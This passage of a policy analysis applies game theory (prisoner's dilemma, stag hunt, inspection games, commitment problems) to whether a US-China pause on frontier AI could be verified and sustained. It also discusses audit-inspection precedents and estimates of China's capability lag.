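The agreement was still working in October, when the PCAOB's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China. He watched inspections in Shanghai and met the head of the securities regulator in Beijing, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). The 2022 test had taken place entirely in Hong Kong, so American inspectors had since gained access to the mainland. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reported the American position that standards would not drop and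 that cooperation depended on continued full access.

Beijing has new ways to withdraw cooperation. The Standard's *US warns recent Beijing rules make China 'riskier' for firms* (2026) reported that on 30 November American officials warned companies about recent Chinese rules, one of which blocks cooperation with "improper" foreign laws. In May China had urged organisations not to cooperate with a European investigation into Nuctech, a Chinese company.

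### What gained access, and what it left open

Huawei accepted inspection because it wanted to sell in Britain, and Beijing accepted it because Chinese companies wanted American investors. Years of talks before 2020 had achieved little without the threat of losing those investors. A delegation with nothing to offer or withhold can still expect a cool reception. *The Uninvited Inspectors*, a commentary published on a Chinese state website, reports that a commission that advises Congress on China visited Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou in July 2026 but failed to meet some leading technology companies (王, 2026).

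For AI, Washington's most obvious equivalent leverage is access to American chips. It could allow more sales to firms that admit inspectors. Beijing has no such leverage over the leading American laboratories, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China. It would have to offer something else, such as minerals that American industry needs or its own compliance. Neither of the earlier cases is a precedent for reciprocal inspection, because no Chinese official inspected BT's software or an American auditor's files in return.

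Beijing also had less at stake when it gave up some secrecy about corporate accounts to keep companies listed in New York. It would presumably want far more in exchange for opening laboratories whose work it considers vital to its security, and might refuse whatever it was offered.

Both inspections were much better at catching careless or dishonest firms than at constraining a government. The British centre exposed bad engineering, and the Americans exposed bad auditing and cheating on tests. Neither kind of access would help inspectors find undeclared compute.

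Inspectors also keep their access only as long as their country has leverage. The PCAOB can reverse its finding whenever Chinese authorities obstruct its work, which gives them a reason to keep cooperating. The supply of American chips would provide less leverage if Chinese firms learned to do without them, since those firms could then refuse inspections and lose little.

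## Whether each side gains by keeping the promise

A government that is able to keep an agreement will still break it if it gains more by doing so. A payoff is a number for how much a government values an outcome after allowing for risks and costs. The government expects a payoff of T (temptation) if it advances its AI while the rival pauses, C (cooperation) if both pause, R (race) if both race, and S (sucker) if it pauses while the rival advances. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on one another, uses the ranking of these payoffs to work out which promises the two sides would keep.

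### Four payoffs from survival, control and cost

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assigns each country a payoff of 1 for survival, whoever ends up in charge, and another 4 for full strategic control. A country that advances alone gets all of the control; otherwise the two countries get half each. Developing frontier AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, while pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys both survival and control is 10 per cent if neither country advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do.

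| Payoff | This country | Its rival | Chance of surviving | Value if it survives | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | Advances | Pauses | 0.8 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| C | Pauses | Pauses | 0.9 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| R | Advances | Advances | 0.6 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0.8 | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| S | Pauses | Advances | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

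A mutual pause leaves each country 1.5 better off than a race, with 0.9 of that coming from lower risk and 0.6 from saved development costs. But each country does better by advancing, whether its rival pauses (3.2 against 2.5) or advances (1.0 against 0.6). Both governments can work this out, so they end up in what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, where both advance and get 1.0 each when they could have had 2.5.

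Gan says that the values given to survival and control are not based on evidence, so 3.2 is not an estimate. The numbers are still useful for finding which belief matters most. Suppose a government thinks that advancing alone carries a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe instead of 20. T falls to 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.2 and S to 0.4, while C and R stay the same. A country whose rival has paused now does better by pausing too. This becomes true once the risk of advancing alone passes 34 per cent.

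When C is greater than T, the game is a stag hunt. Two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers the stag, but a hunter who waits for it while the other chases hares catches nothing.

### Deterrence or assurance

In a prisoner's dilemma, convincing a government that its rival will comply doesn't help, because it would still gain 0.7 by cheating even if it were certain of that. The agreement has to make cheating less attractive through deterrence, which means finding breaches and responding to them.

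In a stag hunt, neither government wants to cheat on a rival that it trusts, so each needs assurance that the other will pause. How sure it needs to be depends on the payoffs. Let x be the chance that the rival pauses. With the riskier values, pausing is worth 2.5x + 0.4(1 − x) and advancing is worth 2.2x + 1.0(1 − x), so a government should pause if x is above two-thirds. If pausing while the rival advances were worth −0.8 instead of 0.4, the government would need to be 86 per cent sure that the rival would pause.

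A post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, offers a simpler test for superintelligence. If a world in which nobody builds it is worth zero, winning is worth W, doom is worth −D, and the chance of doom is p, then building it alone is worth (1 − p)W − pD. This is negative whenever p exceeds W/(W + D). A country that considers doom nine times as bad as winning is good should therefore not build superintelligence while its rival has paused if p is above 10 per cent. If it considers doom 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent. The formula leaves out the harm from losing the race, because a country whose rival has paused isn't about to lose. That harm affects only how much assurance the country needs that its rival has paused.

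The ratio of D to W depends on values, and leaders may not share the author's. One reader replied that rapid progress could determine whether an individual leader dies of old age or lives almost indefinitely. A leader in that position might cheat despite a risk that would horrify most citizens.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also reject the prisoner's dilemma. Two beliefs often motivate a race: that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states put survival first. They argue that if both are true, a race would raise the risks of war between great powers, loss of control over AI and damage to liberal democracy. They call the situation a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt.

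But evidence that a race is dangerous mainly lowers R. Whether the game is a stag hunt depends on T, the payoff from advancing while the rival stands still. A country with no competitor close behind could spend longer on safety, so a government could believe, without contradiction, that racing is reckless and that cheating on a paused rival is fairly safe. The argument that the game is a stag hunt is strongest if nobody knows how to control the technology, even when developing it slowly.

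Public statements are little help in telling the games apart. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor also paused. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Players in either game would say the same, since C is above R in both. The games differ in what a government would do if it knew that its rival had paused and that nobody could see inside its own laboratories. Restraint without asking for anything in return is some evidence of a stag hunt, but its absence proves little, because a government in a stag hunt also races if it distrusts its rival.

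The two governments may face different incentives. If Washington put the risk of advancing alone at 40 per cent and Beijing put it at 20, Washington would keep an agreement that it trusted and Beijing would cheat on one that it could evade. Someone judging an offer therefore needs the rival's estimate of the risk as well as their own. Without good evidence of that estimate, it is safer to assume a prisoner's dilemma. Goodwill alone won't deter a cheat, but monitoring that is good enough to do so will usually reassure an honest partner too.

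### When the choice comes round again

Gan's game runs once and then ends. Governments that deal with each other for years can punish a breach by refusing to cooperate later, and this is the usual reason for optimism about a prisoner's dilemma. To see how far it goes, suppose that each country receives the payoffs in the table every quarter. (A 40 per cent chance of catastrophe could hardly recur every quarter, so here the numbers only measure how good each situation is relative to the others.)

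Let δ be the weight that a government puts on the next period compared with the present one. A δ of 0.9 means that a gain next quarter counts for nine-tenths of the same gain today, perhaps because the leader might be out of office by then. Suppose that a breach stays hidden for k periods, and that discovery ends cooperation for good. The cheat gets T for k periods and R from then on. The hidden periods carry a share 1 − δᵏ of the total weight and the later ones carry δᵏ. Compliance pays if

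C ≥ (1 − δᵏ)T + δᵏR, or δᵏ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R) = 0.7/2.2 = 0.318.

With δ at 0.9, the other side must find the breach within 10 periods, because 0.9¹⁰ is 0.349 and 0.9¹¹ is 0.314. That is two and a half years if each period is a quarter. The limit would be five periods with δ at 0.8 and 22 with δ at 0.95.

S does not appear in the condition, because the victim's loss does not affect the cheater's incentive. It still matters to anyone deciding whether to sign, since two agreements could give the rival the same incentive to cheat but expose the signatory to very different harm if the rival cheats.

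The calculation assumes that the victim can always go back to an even race. With AI it may be too late. A secret advance could give the cheat a lead that it uses to speed up its own research, disable the rival's systems or dictate terms. Suppose the victim discovers a breach after just one period, but with probability q the cheat has already settled the race for good and keeps receiving T. Compliance now requires

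δ(1 − q) ≥ 0.318.

With δ at 0.9, q can be at most about 0.65. If permanent victory were worth 4 per period instead of 3.2, the limit would fall to 0.47.

Slow detection also matters more when a breach could settle the race. A breach that stays hidden for five periods is worth attempting if it has more than a 46 per cent chance of settling the race by then, but one that stays hidden for ten periods needs only a 9 per cent chance. If each hidden period brings a 10 per cent chance of settling the race, the longest detection delay at which keeping the promise still pays falls from ten periods to five.

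This makes repeated play much less reassuring than usual. When delayed discovery is the only problem, a government that cares enough about the future will comply even if discovery takes decades. But the gains from a decisive breach also lie in the future, so even a perfectly patient government, with δ equal to 1, would cheat if q were above 0.68. Trade agreements rarely face this difficulty, because a country that cheats on tariffs for a year doesn't destroy its partner's ability to retaliate. The next section covers how long a country has before a secret advance becomes decisive.

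Cooperation can fail even where it could be sustained. If each government expects the other to race in every period, each does best by racing too, however patient they both are.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), how long a breach can go undetected without undermining an agreement depends partly on the risk of disaster. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster may strike and end both firms' profits. If the risk is low, only racing is stable. If it is high, the firms can keep pace with safety knowledge however long their internal progress stays hidden. At intermediate risk, each firm holds back as long as the other appears to and races for ever if it discovers a breach, but this works only if breaches are discovered soon enough.

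Some of the paper's example values show how short the monitoring lag must be. Suppose that firms which get ahead of safety face a constant risk that would bring a disaster after 1.33 units of time on average. By the paper's formula, restraint lasts only if the lag is below 0.27 units, about a fifth of that wait. If the risk is higher, so that the average wait is 1.11 units, restraint can last with a lag of up to 0.61 units. When the technology is more dangerous, a firm that cheats has less time to benefit from its lead, so monitoring can be slower. The model is of firms, but the authors think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

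### Why inspectors should be hard to predict

So far we have assumed that the victim discovers the breach after a while. In practice, someone has to decide when to look. Dresher and Kuhn began studying this problem in the early 1960s with Cold War arms control in mind, according to *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015). In the simplest inspection game, one side chooses whether to inspect and the other whether to cheat.

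If the inspector always visited, the other side would comply and the visits would waste money. If the inspector therefore stopped visiting, the other side would gain by cheating, and visits would become worthwhile again. The only stable outcome is for the inspector to visit at random and the other side to cheat at random, each at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between its two options.

In the table, a government that complies gets 2.5. If it cheats, it gets 3.2 when nobody inspects and 1.0 when an inspector catches it and the race resumes. It does equally well either way when the chance of an inspection is 0.7/2.2, or 32 per cent. Suppose an inspection lowers the inspecting government's payoff by 0.05. If that government catches a cheat, it can restart its own programme and get 1.0 instead of 0.6, a gain of 0.4. Inspecting is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of cheating is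 at least 0.05/0.4, or 12.5 per cent. In equilibrium, one side inspects 32 per cent of the time and the other cheats 12.5 per cent of the time.

A larger penalty would reduce inspections but not cheating. If the cheat ended up with 0 instead of 1.0 when caught, an inspection rate of 22 per cent would be enough to keep it indifferent between cheating and complying. The inspector would therefore inspect less often, and the rate of cheating would stay at 12.5 per cent, because it depends on the inspector's cost per visit and gain from a discovery, neither of which has changed. Lowering the cost to 0.02 per visit would reduce the rate of cheating to 5 per cent.

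The inspector can avoid this result by committing to a rate in advance. In the model of *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), an inspector who can commit to inspecting at random with the equilibrium probabilities gets full compliance until the inspections run out. A treaty could do this by fixing the overall rate of visits and choosing the sites by lot, so that a government couldn't cut back after a few uneventful years. A larger penalty would then let the treaty set a lower rate without inviting cheating.

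The words "as long as inspections remain" matter because many agreements limit the number of visits, and the inspected side knows when they have run out. Suppose an inspector has one visit to use over two periods, gains 1 by catching a violation and loses 1 by missing it, with the violator's payoffs reversed. The inspector should use the visit in the first period with probability one-third and otherwise save it. Once the visit has been used, the other side can cheat in the second period without being caught. An AI agreement should therefore avoid annual quotas that either side can use up early in the year, or should add inspections at times the inspected side can't predict.

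Inspectors can also miss a violation or raise a false alarm, as *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) sets out. If a visit catches only half of all violations, the rate of visits has to double to 64 per cent. If it catches fewer than 32 per cent, even constant inspection will not deter cheating. False alarms make compliance less rewarding. Suppose that inspectors visit in every period and wrongly accuse an honest government 10 per cent of the time, and that each false accusation sets off a race. Honesty is then worth 2.35 instead of 2.5, and inspectors have to catch 39 per cent of real violations to deter cheating.

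### Why recent models disagree about a moratorium

The payoffs above came from inputs one economist chose. Other researchers have modelled the same choice since 2025 and reached conclusions that look incompatible.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, model two identical countries, each choosing a normal or an accelerated programme. Exactly one will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. If the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived drawbacks of accelerating, both accelerate. If the drawbacks are greater, cooperation becomes more stable, though both may still accelerate. This is the same shift from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the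 Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, finds that risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that self-interest can favour a moratorium on superintelligence. The paper assumes a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if a country wins by racing. For two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all contest, with little doubt that superintelligence can be built, its formulas imply that a mutual pause is stable if the harm from losing control is at least 1.59 times the value of a safe win. Below that, both race. A country will pause while its rival races only if the harm is at least 8.86 times that value. Between the two figures, each country pauses if it expects the other to.

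A large capability gap changes the outcome. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both countries made the same choice. For costs between about 1.35 and 3.56, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower races to overtake it. If Washington is as far ahead as President Trump believes, it should worry that an agreement would suit its own interests but not Beijing's.

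In this model, however, a country that pauses can still win. It has an 18 per cent chance if it is level with a racing rival, and if both pause, one of them still gets superintelligence, safely. Pausing is therefore closer to careful development than to a halt, in which a country gives up superintelligence for as long as the agreement lasts. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, and cite President Biden's 2023 executive order among their evidence, but the order's revocation shows that American policy has not moved steadily in that direction.

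Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that the size of the possible disaster has no deterrent effect in a race for AGI. Suppose that deployment costs 10, the prize is worth 20, the AI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and each country would lose 100 in a disaster. Deploying first is worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 − 10 = −14. Letting the rival deploy first is worth −0.2 × 100 = −20, since the disaster would strike both countries, so a country loses less by deploying first. If each country would lose 1,000 in a disaster, the payoffs are −194 and −200, and deploying first is still better by 6.

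The loss from a disaster appears on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels out. "Suicide region" is Tan's term for the range of prizes for which a country deploys at an expected loss. In this example, the region runs from 12.5 to 37.5 when the loss from a disaster is 100, and up to 262.5 when it is 1,000.

The comparison leaves out the case where neither country deploys, which would be worth 0 here, more than either alternative. Tan omits it deliberately, because he models a race already under way and takes the rival's acceleration as given, whereas Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins. Tan also contrasts AGI with nuclear deterrence, where a country that holds back can expect to survive. Under that assumption, the harm a disaster would cause does deter deployment, and in the example no country would deploy for a prize worth less than 37.5.

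The models therefore differ mainly in what a country expects to happen if it waits. A worse disaster is a stronger reason for restraint if the rival will also stop, or can still be made to stop, but not if the rival will go ahead regardless. An agreement could move the two governments from the second situation to the first, provided that each can see the other's restraint. A suspected breach could move them back within days, and officials who reasoned like Roussel and colleagues when they signed might then reason like Tan.

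Tan's model also assumes that the winner takes everything and that both sides expect the same level of safety. Both assumptions matter when the rivals have different political systems. If the loser received a quarter of the prize, the prize would have to reach 25 instead of 12.5 before anyone rushed to deploy, and with an equal split nobody would rush. If Washington considered its own AI 80 per cent likely to be safe and China's only 70 per cent, waiting would be worth −30 to Washington instead of −20. Washington would then be keener to go first, especially if the potential disaster were larger. Beijing could likewise believe that its own AI was safer and be keener to go first.

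Each government also has to stop without knowing whether the other will. In *Racing to Ruin*, rational firms that see each other's decisions immediately always stop at some point if the danger grows large enough relative to the profits, because a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and follow. If detection is slow, both may race until disaster strikes. In the paper's numerical example, such a race can persist only if detection takes on average 15 times as long as the disaster would. Rather poor monitoring is therefore enough for firms that are sure their rivals are rational.

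When rivals distrust each other, faster monitoring can prevent them from cooperating. Suppose, in the same example, that each firm sees only about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is the kind that would ever stop. Both can still agree to stop at once if news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive. If news arrives faster than that, the agreement fails because each firm prefers to keep racing until it sees the other stop. Cooperation becomes possible again only when news takes less than about 0.56 units, because it is then worthwhile to stop first and wait for the other to follow. Governments that distrust each other might therefore do better to begin a pause in small matched steps, so that neither gains much by waiting for the other to act.

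### A shared interest is not yet a bargain

In every model here where cooperation succeeds, both countries stand to gain from it. But a government may agree that a race is dangerous and still reject the terms on offer. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, makes this objection to Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a pause with shared research. The governments would still have to settle who keeps the lead, who gets access to frontier research, who inspects sites linked to the armed forces and how to divide the gains after the pause. Beijing would be drawn to a deal that shared research and gave Chinese firms time to catch up, but Washington would probably refuse it for the same reasons. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment.

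A change to Gan's inputs shows how this can happen. Suppose the leader expects to get 80 per cent of the control from a race, and the race carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe instead of 40. Racing is then worth 0.8 × (1 + 3.2) − 0.8 = 2.56 to the leader. A pause that split control equally would be worth 2.5, so the leader would refuse it, even though the two countries together would gain from it. The leader would accept a pause if it expected to get at least about 52 per cent of the control.

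By the same formula, the follower would accept any split, even one that left it no control, because racing is worth 0.64 to it and a safe but powerless future is worth 0.7. It is hard to imagine the Chinese Communist Party agreeing to that. Friedman argues that Chinese leaders could fully understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI in a consortium that exposed their research and reduced the Party's power. Negotiators may therefore be wrong to expect Beijing to agree once it understands the danger, since the two sides may differ in what they value.

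Better monitoring can show that a government is keeping its promise, but it can't make a poor bargain worth keeping. By Friedman's account, Plan A puts its own chance of happening at only 3 to 15 per cent, and estimates a 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

A bargain is still possible. In the example, a wide range of splits would leave both countries better off, and concessions outside AI could widen it. Friedman suggests conditional relief from export controls, alongside narrow obligations that either side can reverse. But whether a split is acceptable depends on what each country could get from a race, and that changes as the follower catches up. Beijing might accept terms this year that it would want to renegotiate once its models were as good as America's.

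## What changes when the side that is behind catches up

Two governments may both prefer a deal to a race and still fail to sign one, because one of them will be stronger later and cannot credibly promise not to use that strength. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Fearon described it in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), a paper on why states fight when war destroys things they could have divided. Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that a large, rapid shift in power can cause a war even between states that know everything about each other. The same reasoning applies to a race to build AI, because it is also costly.

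### A deal that both sides want and neither can keep

Suppose influence over AI is worth 100 a year for the next five years, and a leader and a follower must divide it. Either can start an all-out race at any time. A race reduces each side's payoff by 20, and the winner gets all the influence for the remaining years. The leader would have an 80 per cent chance of winning a race today, so racing now is worth 0.8 × 500 − 20 = 380 to the leader and 0.2 × 500 − 20 = 80 to the follower. If they instead split the influence 80 to 20 every year, they get 400 and 100, so both prefer the deal.

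Now suppose the follower will draw level after one year. A race would then be worth 0.5 × 400 − 20 = 180 to it, while four more years of the deal would bring it only 80, so it will demand better terms. The leader foresees this and expects at most 400 − 180 = 220 from the last four years. Even if the follower gave up its whole share in the first year, the leader would get only 320 in total. Racing now gives it 380, so it races. The follower would much rather have had the deal, but it cannot commit today to keeping the same terms next year.

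The speed of the change matters as much as its size. A deal would survive if the follower's chance of winning rose to no more than 35 per cent after the first year. It would also survive if the follower caught up in equal steps over the five years, because the follower could concede enough each year that the leader would keep waiting.

A growing lead can also cause a race, this time started by the follower. If the leader's chance of winning is 60 per cent now and will be 90 per cent in a year, the follower can get 0.4 × 500 − 20 = 180 by racing today. Next year a race would be worth 340 to the leader, which leaves at most 60 for the follower, so it can get no more than 160 by waiting. It therefore races today, although it will probably lose.

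Plan A, with its pause and shared research, could create the first problem. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that the plan would bring China close to the United States in compute and give it the same algorithms. By his account of the plan's figures, the United States starts with ten times as much compute as China and has less than twice as much by 2040. China could comply throughout and still end up far better placed to race.

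An agreement that only restricts training could create the second. American firms could keep buying chips to serve customers and later use those chips to train models. If that gave Washington a decisive advantage after three years, Beijing could infer very little about Washington's compliance in the third year from its compliance in the first two.

Both problems can arise even when both sides sign in good faith, so good intelligence about the rival's current intentions doesn't solve them. Anyone judging an offer has to estimate what each side could gain by leaving the agreement in each later year, when governments not yet elected or appointed may be in power.

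### Finding a breach in time to answer it

Arms-control officials have never expected to catch every violation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States has considered a treaty effectively verifiable if it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. Under this standard, a treaty could still be safe if a few hidden missiles went undetected, because they would not change the outcome of a war.

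The time available, called the response window, has to cover detecting a possible breach, interpreting the evidence, deciding what it shows and responding. Analysts must interpret the evidence from satellites and inspectors. Political leaders must then decide whether it amounts to a breach, which the Congressional Research Service describes as a matter of judgement because the evidence usually leaves some doubt. Someone then has to carry out the response. If analysts took four months to identify a suspicious data centre, ministers argued for two months and the country's own laboratories took one month to restart, the agreement would be safe only against breaches that took more than seven months to become decisive.

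For AI, a natural measure of the window is catch-up time, which is how long the follower would need to reach a leader that has stopped. Gan, the economist whose payoffs appeared in the previous section, worked out how catch-up time changes.

### Why a six-month lead can last twelve months

In Gan's model the follower advances in two ways. It does its own research at speed a, and it picks up knowledge from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a share δ of the capability gap each month. (This δ is unrelated to the weight on the future in the previous section.) If the gap is G, the follower moves forward by a + δG a month. Once the leader stops, the gap shrinks at that speed and reaches zero after

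T* = ln(1 + u)/δ months, where u = δG/a.

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops.

Suppose the leader has been advancing by one unit a month and is six units ahead. The follower has been keeping pace, gaining 0.8 units a month through diffusion and 0.2 through its own research, so δ is about 13 per cent and u is 4. If the leader stops, the follower takes about twelve months to draw level, rather than the six it would need at its original speed, because it has less to learn from the leader as the gap narrows. After six months it still has nearly two units to go and has slowed to less than half that speed.

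The more a follower depends on the leader's work, the longer a leader that stops will stay ahead. A follower that had kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in six months. Gan took a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of twelve months from judgements by the AI Futures Project, then calculated how much of the follower's progress would have to come from diffusion of the leader's work. In the full version of the model, where research accelerates as AI improves, the result is 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured the true share.

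Some evidence suggests that China's AI progress depends heavily on America's. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that Chinese firms take many of their core ideas from American ones, through public information, leaks and probably espionage. He concludes that slowing American progress might be the most effective way to slow China's. Chinese developers may also benefit from distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that three American agencies, including the FBI, accused Chinese developers on 8 September of distilling advanced American models. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on distillation.

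The follower never overtakes a leader that only slows down, as long as the leader still advances at least as fast as the follower's own research. In Gan's calibration, keeping up that pace takes less than 1 per cent of the leader's compute. But at that pace the lead shrinks almost to nothing, which leaves the leader no time to respond to anything.

### How much monitoring deters a breakout

A breakout succeeds if the follower passes the stopped leader before the leader answers. Gan assumes that monitoring turns up proof of a breach at an average rate of m findings a month. If the response window is w months, the chance of no finding in time is e^(−mw). With the payoffs in the previous section, a government that tries to break out gets 3.2 if nobody finds out in time and 1.0 if the race resumes. It gets 2.5 by complying. Compliance is the better choice if

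m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)] = 0.383.

The number ξ measures the temptation to break out. With a twelve-month window, m must be at least 0.032, which means one finding every 31 months on average. This rate gives only a 32 per cent chance of catching a breakout in time, but that is enough, as it was in the inspection game, because the payoffs are the same.

Deterrence at this level is a poor safeguard if the assumed payoffs are wrong. A government that attempted a breakout anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Cutting that to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring, more than either side in the example would accept. Gan sets each country's monitoring cost at 27 times the monthly rate of findings, and cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so the most either will accept is about 0.056 findings a month. Even that rate would catch slightly under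 half of breakouts within twelve months.

### Why the agreement runs out of time

During the pause, both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so after a year the follower could do its own research twice as fast. The visible gap between the two countries' models stays the same, but a secret programme would close it sooner. The time needed to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

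A fixed inspection standard can therefore become obsolete while both sides are complying. Suppose an agreement requires inspectors to find any breach within a year. The follower starts cheating in month 12, and the inspectors find out ten months later. They have met the standard, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they found the breach.

Deterrence requires ξ/w findings a month, so a shorter window w requires more monitoring. The countries will support enough monitoring to produce at most 0.056 findings a month, which is sufficient only while the window is at least 6.9 months long. The window becomes shorter than that in month 18.9. Deterrence is still possible afterwards, but the burden of monitoring exceeds what the two countries gain from cooperating.

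| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equally good safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would get 55 per cent of control in a race, up from 50 | 10.8 |
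| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind | Cannot start |

Shared safety research makes the pause less dangerous. In Gan's simulation, raising the follower's safety work to the leader's standard cuts the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. The value of cooperation rises from 2.5 to 2.6, so cheating is less tempting and both sides are willing to spend more on monitoring. The 31.8 in the third row reflects the end of the pause, because after that point the scheduled restart would come before a breakout could succeed.

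In the last row, the follower has equal compute and does not rely on diffusion, so it needs only 4.4 months to close a six-month gap. Once the two countries are also equal in capability, any secret advance puts the cheat ahead at once. How long an agreement can last then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. In the example, no agreement can start if a six-month lead is decisive, but cooperation can last until month 12.4 if only a twelve-month lead is.

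These dates depend heavily on the assumption that being overtaken is decisive, and Gan's own simulation gives some reason to doubt it. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the follower gets ahead. But it then has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at 13 per cent of the leader's pace. The leader restarts, passes it and is still the first to build AI that surpasses top human experts, in month 39.6. A breakout would matter only if the follower could use its temporary lead before then, perhaps to sabotage the leader's data centres.

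Gan also assumes that the leader would need twelve months of secret work before the follower had to fear a breakout, however much compute the leader has added. If that time shrinks as well, the limit can move from month 18.9 to month 12.4. In the model, every finding is true and governments can't renegotiate. The payoffs and the cost of monitoring are illustrative, so the dates don't indicate how long a real treaty would last.

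A more dangerous race does not necessarily make the agreement last longer, either. Gan also tried the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race at full speed ends in catastrophe about 80 per cent of the time. With these risks, the leader would at first rather let a cheating rival win than restart and race it, so its threat to restart is not credible. The threat becomes credible after about six months of safety research, and cooperation can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

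Compute growth looks like the most useful input for negotiators, because they could limit it in the agreement. If the follower's compute stopped growing, its catch-up time would stop falling.

### How far behind China is

Published estimates of the American lead in 2026 range from almost nothing to about nine months. President Trump's figure of "a year or more" is higher than any of them.

The smallest estimates of China's lag come from comparing scores on benchmarks, standard tests of what models can do. Stanford University's AI Index put the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead in March and described the gap as effectively closed, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence measured a gap of 9 per cent in May and 6 per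 cent in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, reported a new low of around 3 per cent in October.

A percentage is hard to convert into time, because when several models score close to the maximum on a test, half a year of progress may add only a point or two. Other researchers therefore look for an older American model that the new Chinese model resembles and count the months between the two releases.

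The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI, the American government's testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring, placed it about eight months behind American models and found the gap widening. DeepSeek had presented the model as close to the American ones of the day. An index from the independent firm Artificial Analysis showed the gap roughly constant, according to the same article. Britain's AI Security Institute found the gap narrowing that year. It estimated that leading Chinese models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

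In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* collected later figures on the gap. Mozilla had estimated in September that openly downloadable models, many of them Chinese, were three to six months behind the frontier. Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months between the Chinese GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Tom's Hardware thought the gap might now reach nine months. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes about seven months.

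Some of the disagreement comes from timing, because the gap changes suddenly whenever someone releases a strong model. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index in July and ninth by September. In late November the best Chinese model scored 47 on the index and the best American model scored 65, although Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the meantime. All these comparisons also leave out models that laboratories have built but not released, and those models would matter most in a breakout.

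Judging whether an agreement is possible requires knowing how long catch-up would take as well as the size of the gap. If diffusion supplies four-fifths of China's progress, catch-up takes roughly twice as long as the lead, so a lead of three to nine months gives six to eighteen months. If diffusion supplies slightly under three-fifths, the range is about four and a half to thirteen and a half months. Gan's example needs a catch-up time of 6.9 months at the start, which falls within both ranges, so the current estimates are too far apart to show whether such an agreement could begin.

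### What chip controls do to the window

The American rules of November 2026 make it harder for Chinese firms to rent advanced chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. Tom's Hardware cites reports that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has delayed releases because it has less access to such chips, and that data centres in the region now have spare capacity.

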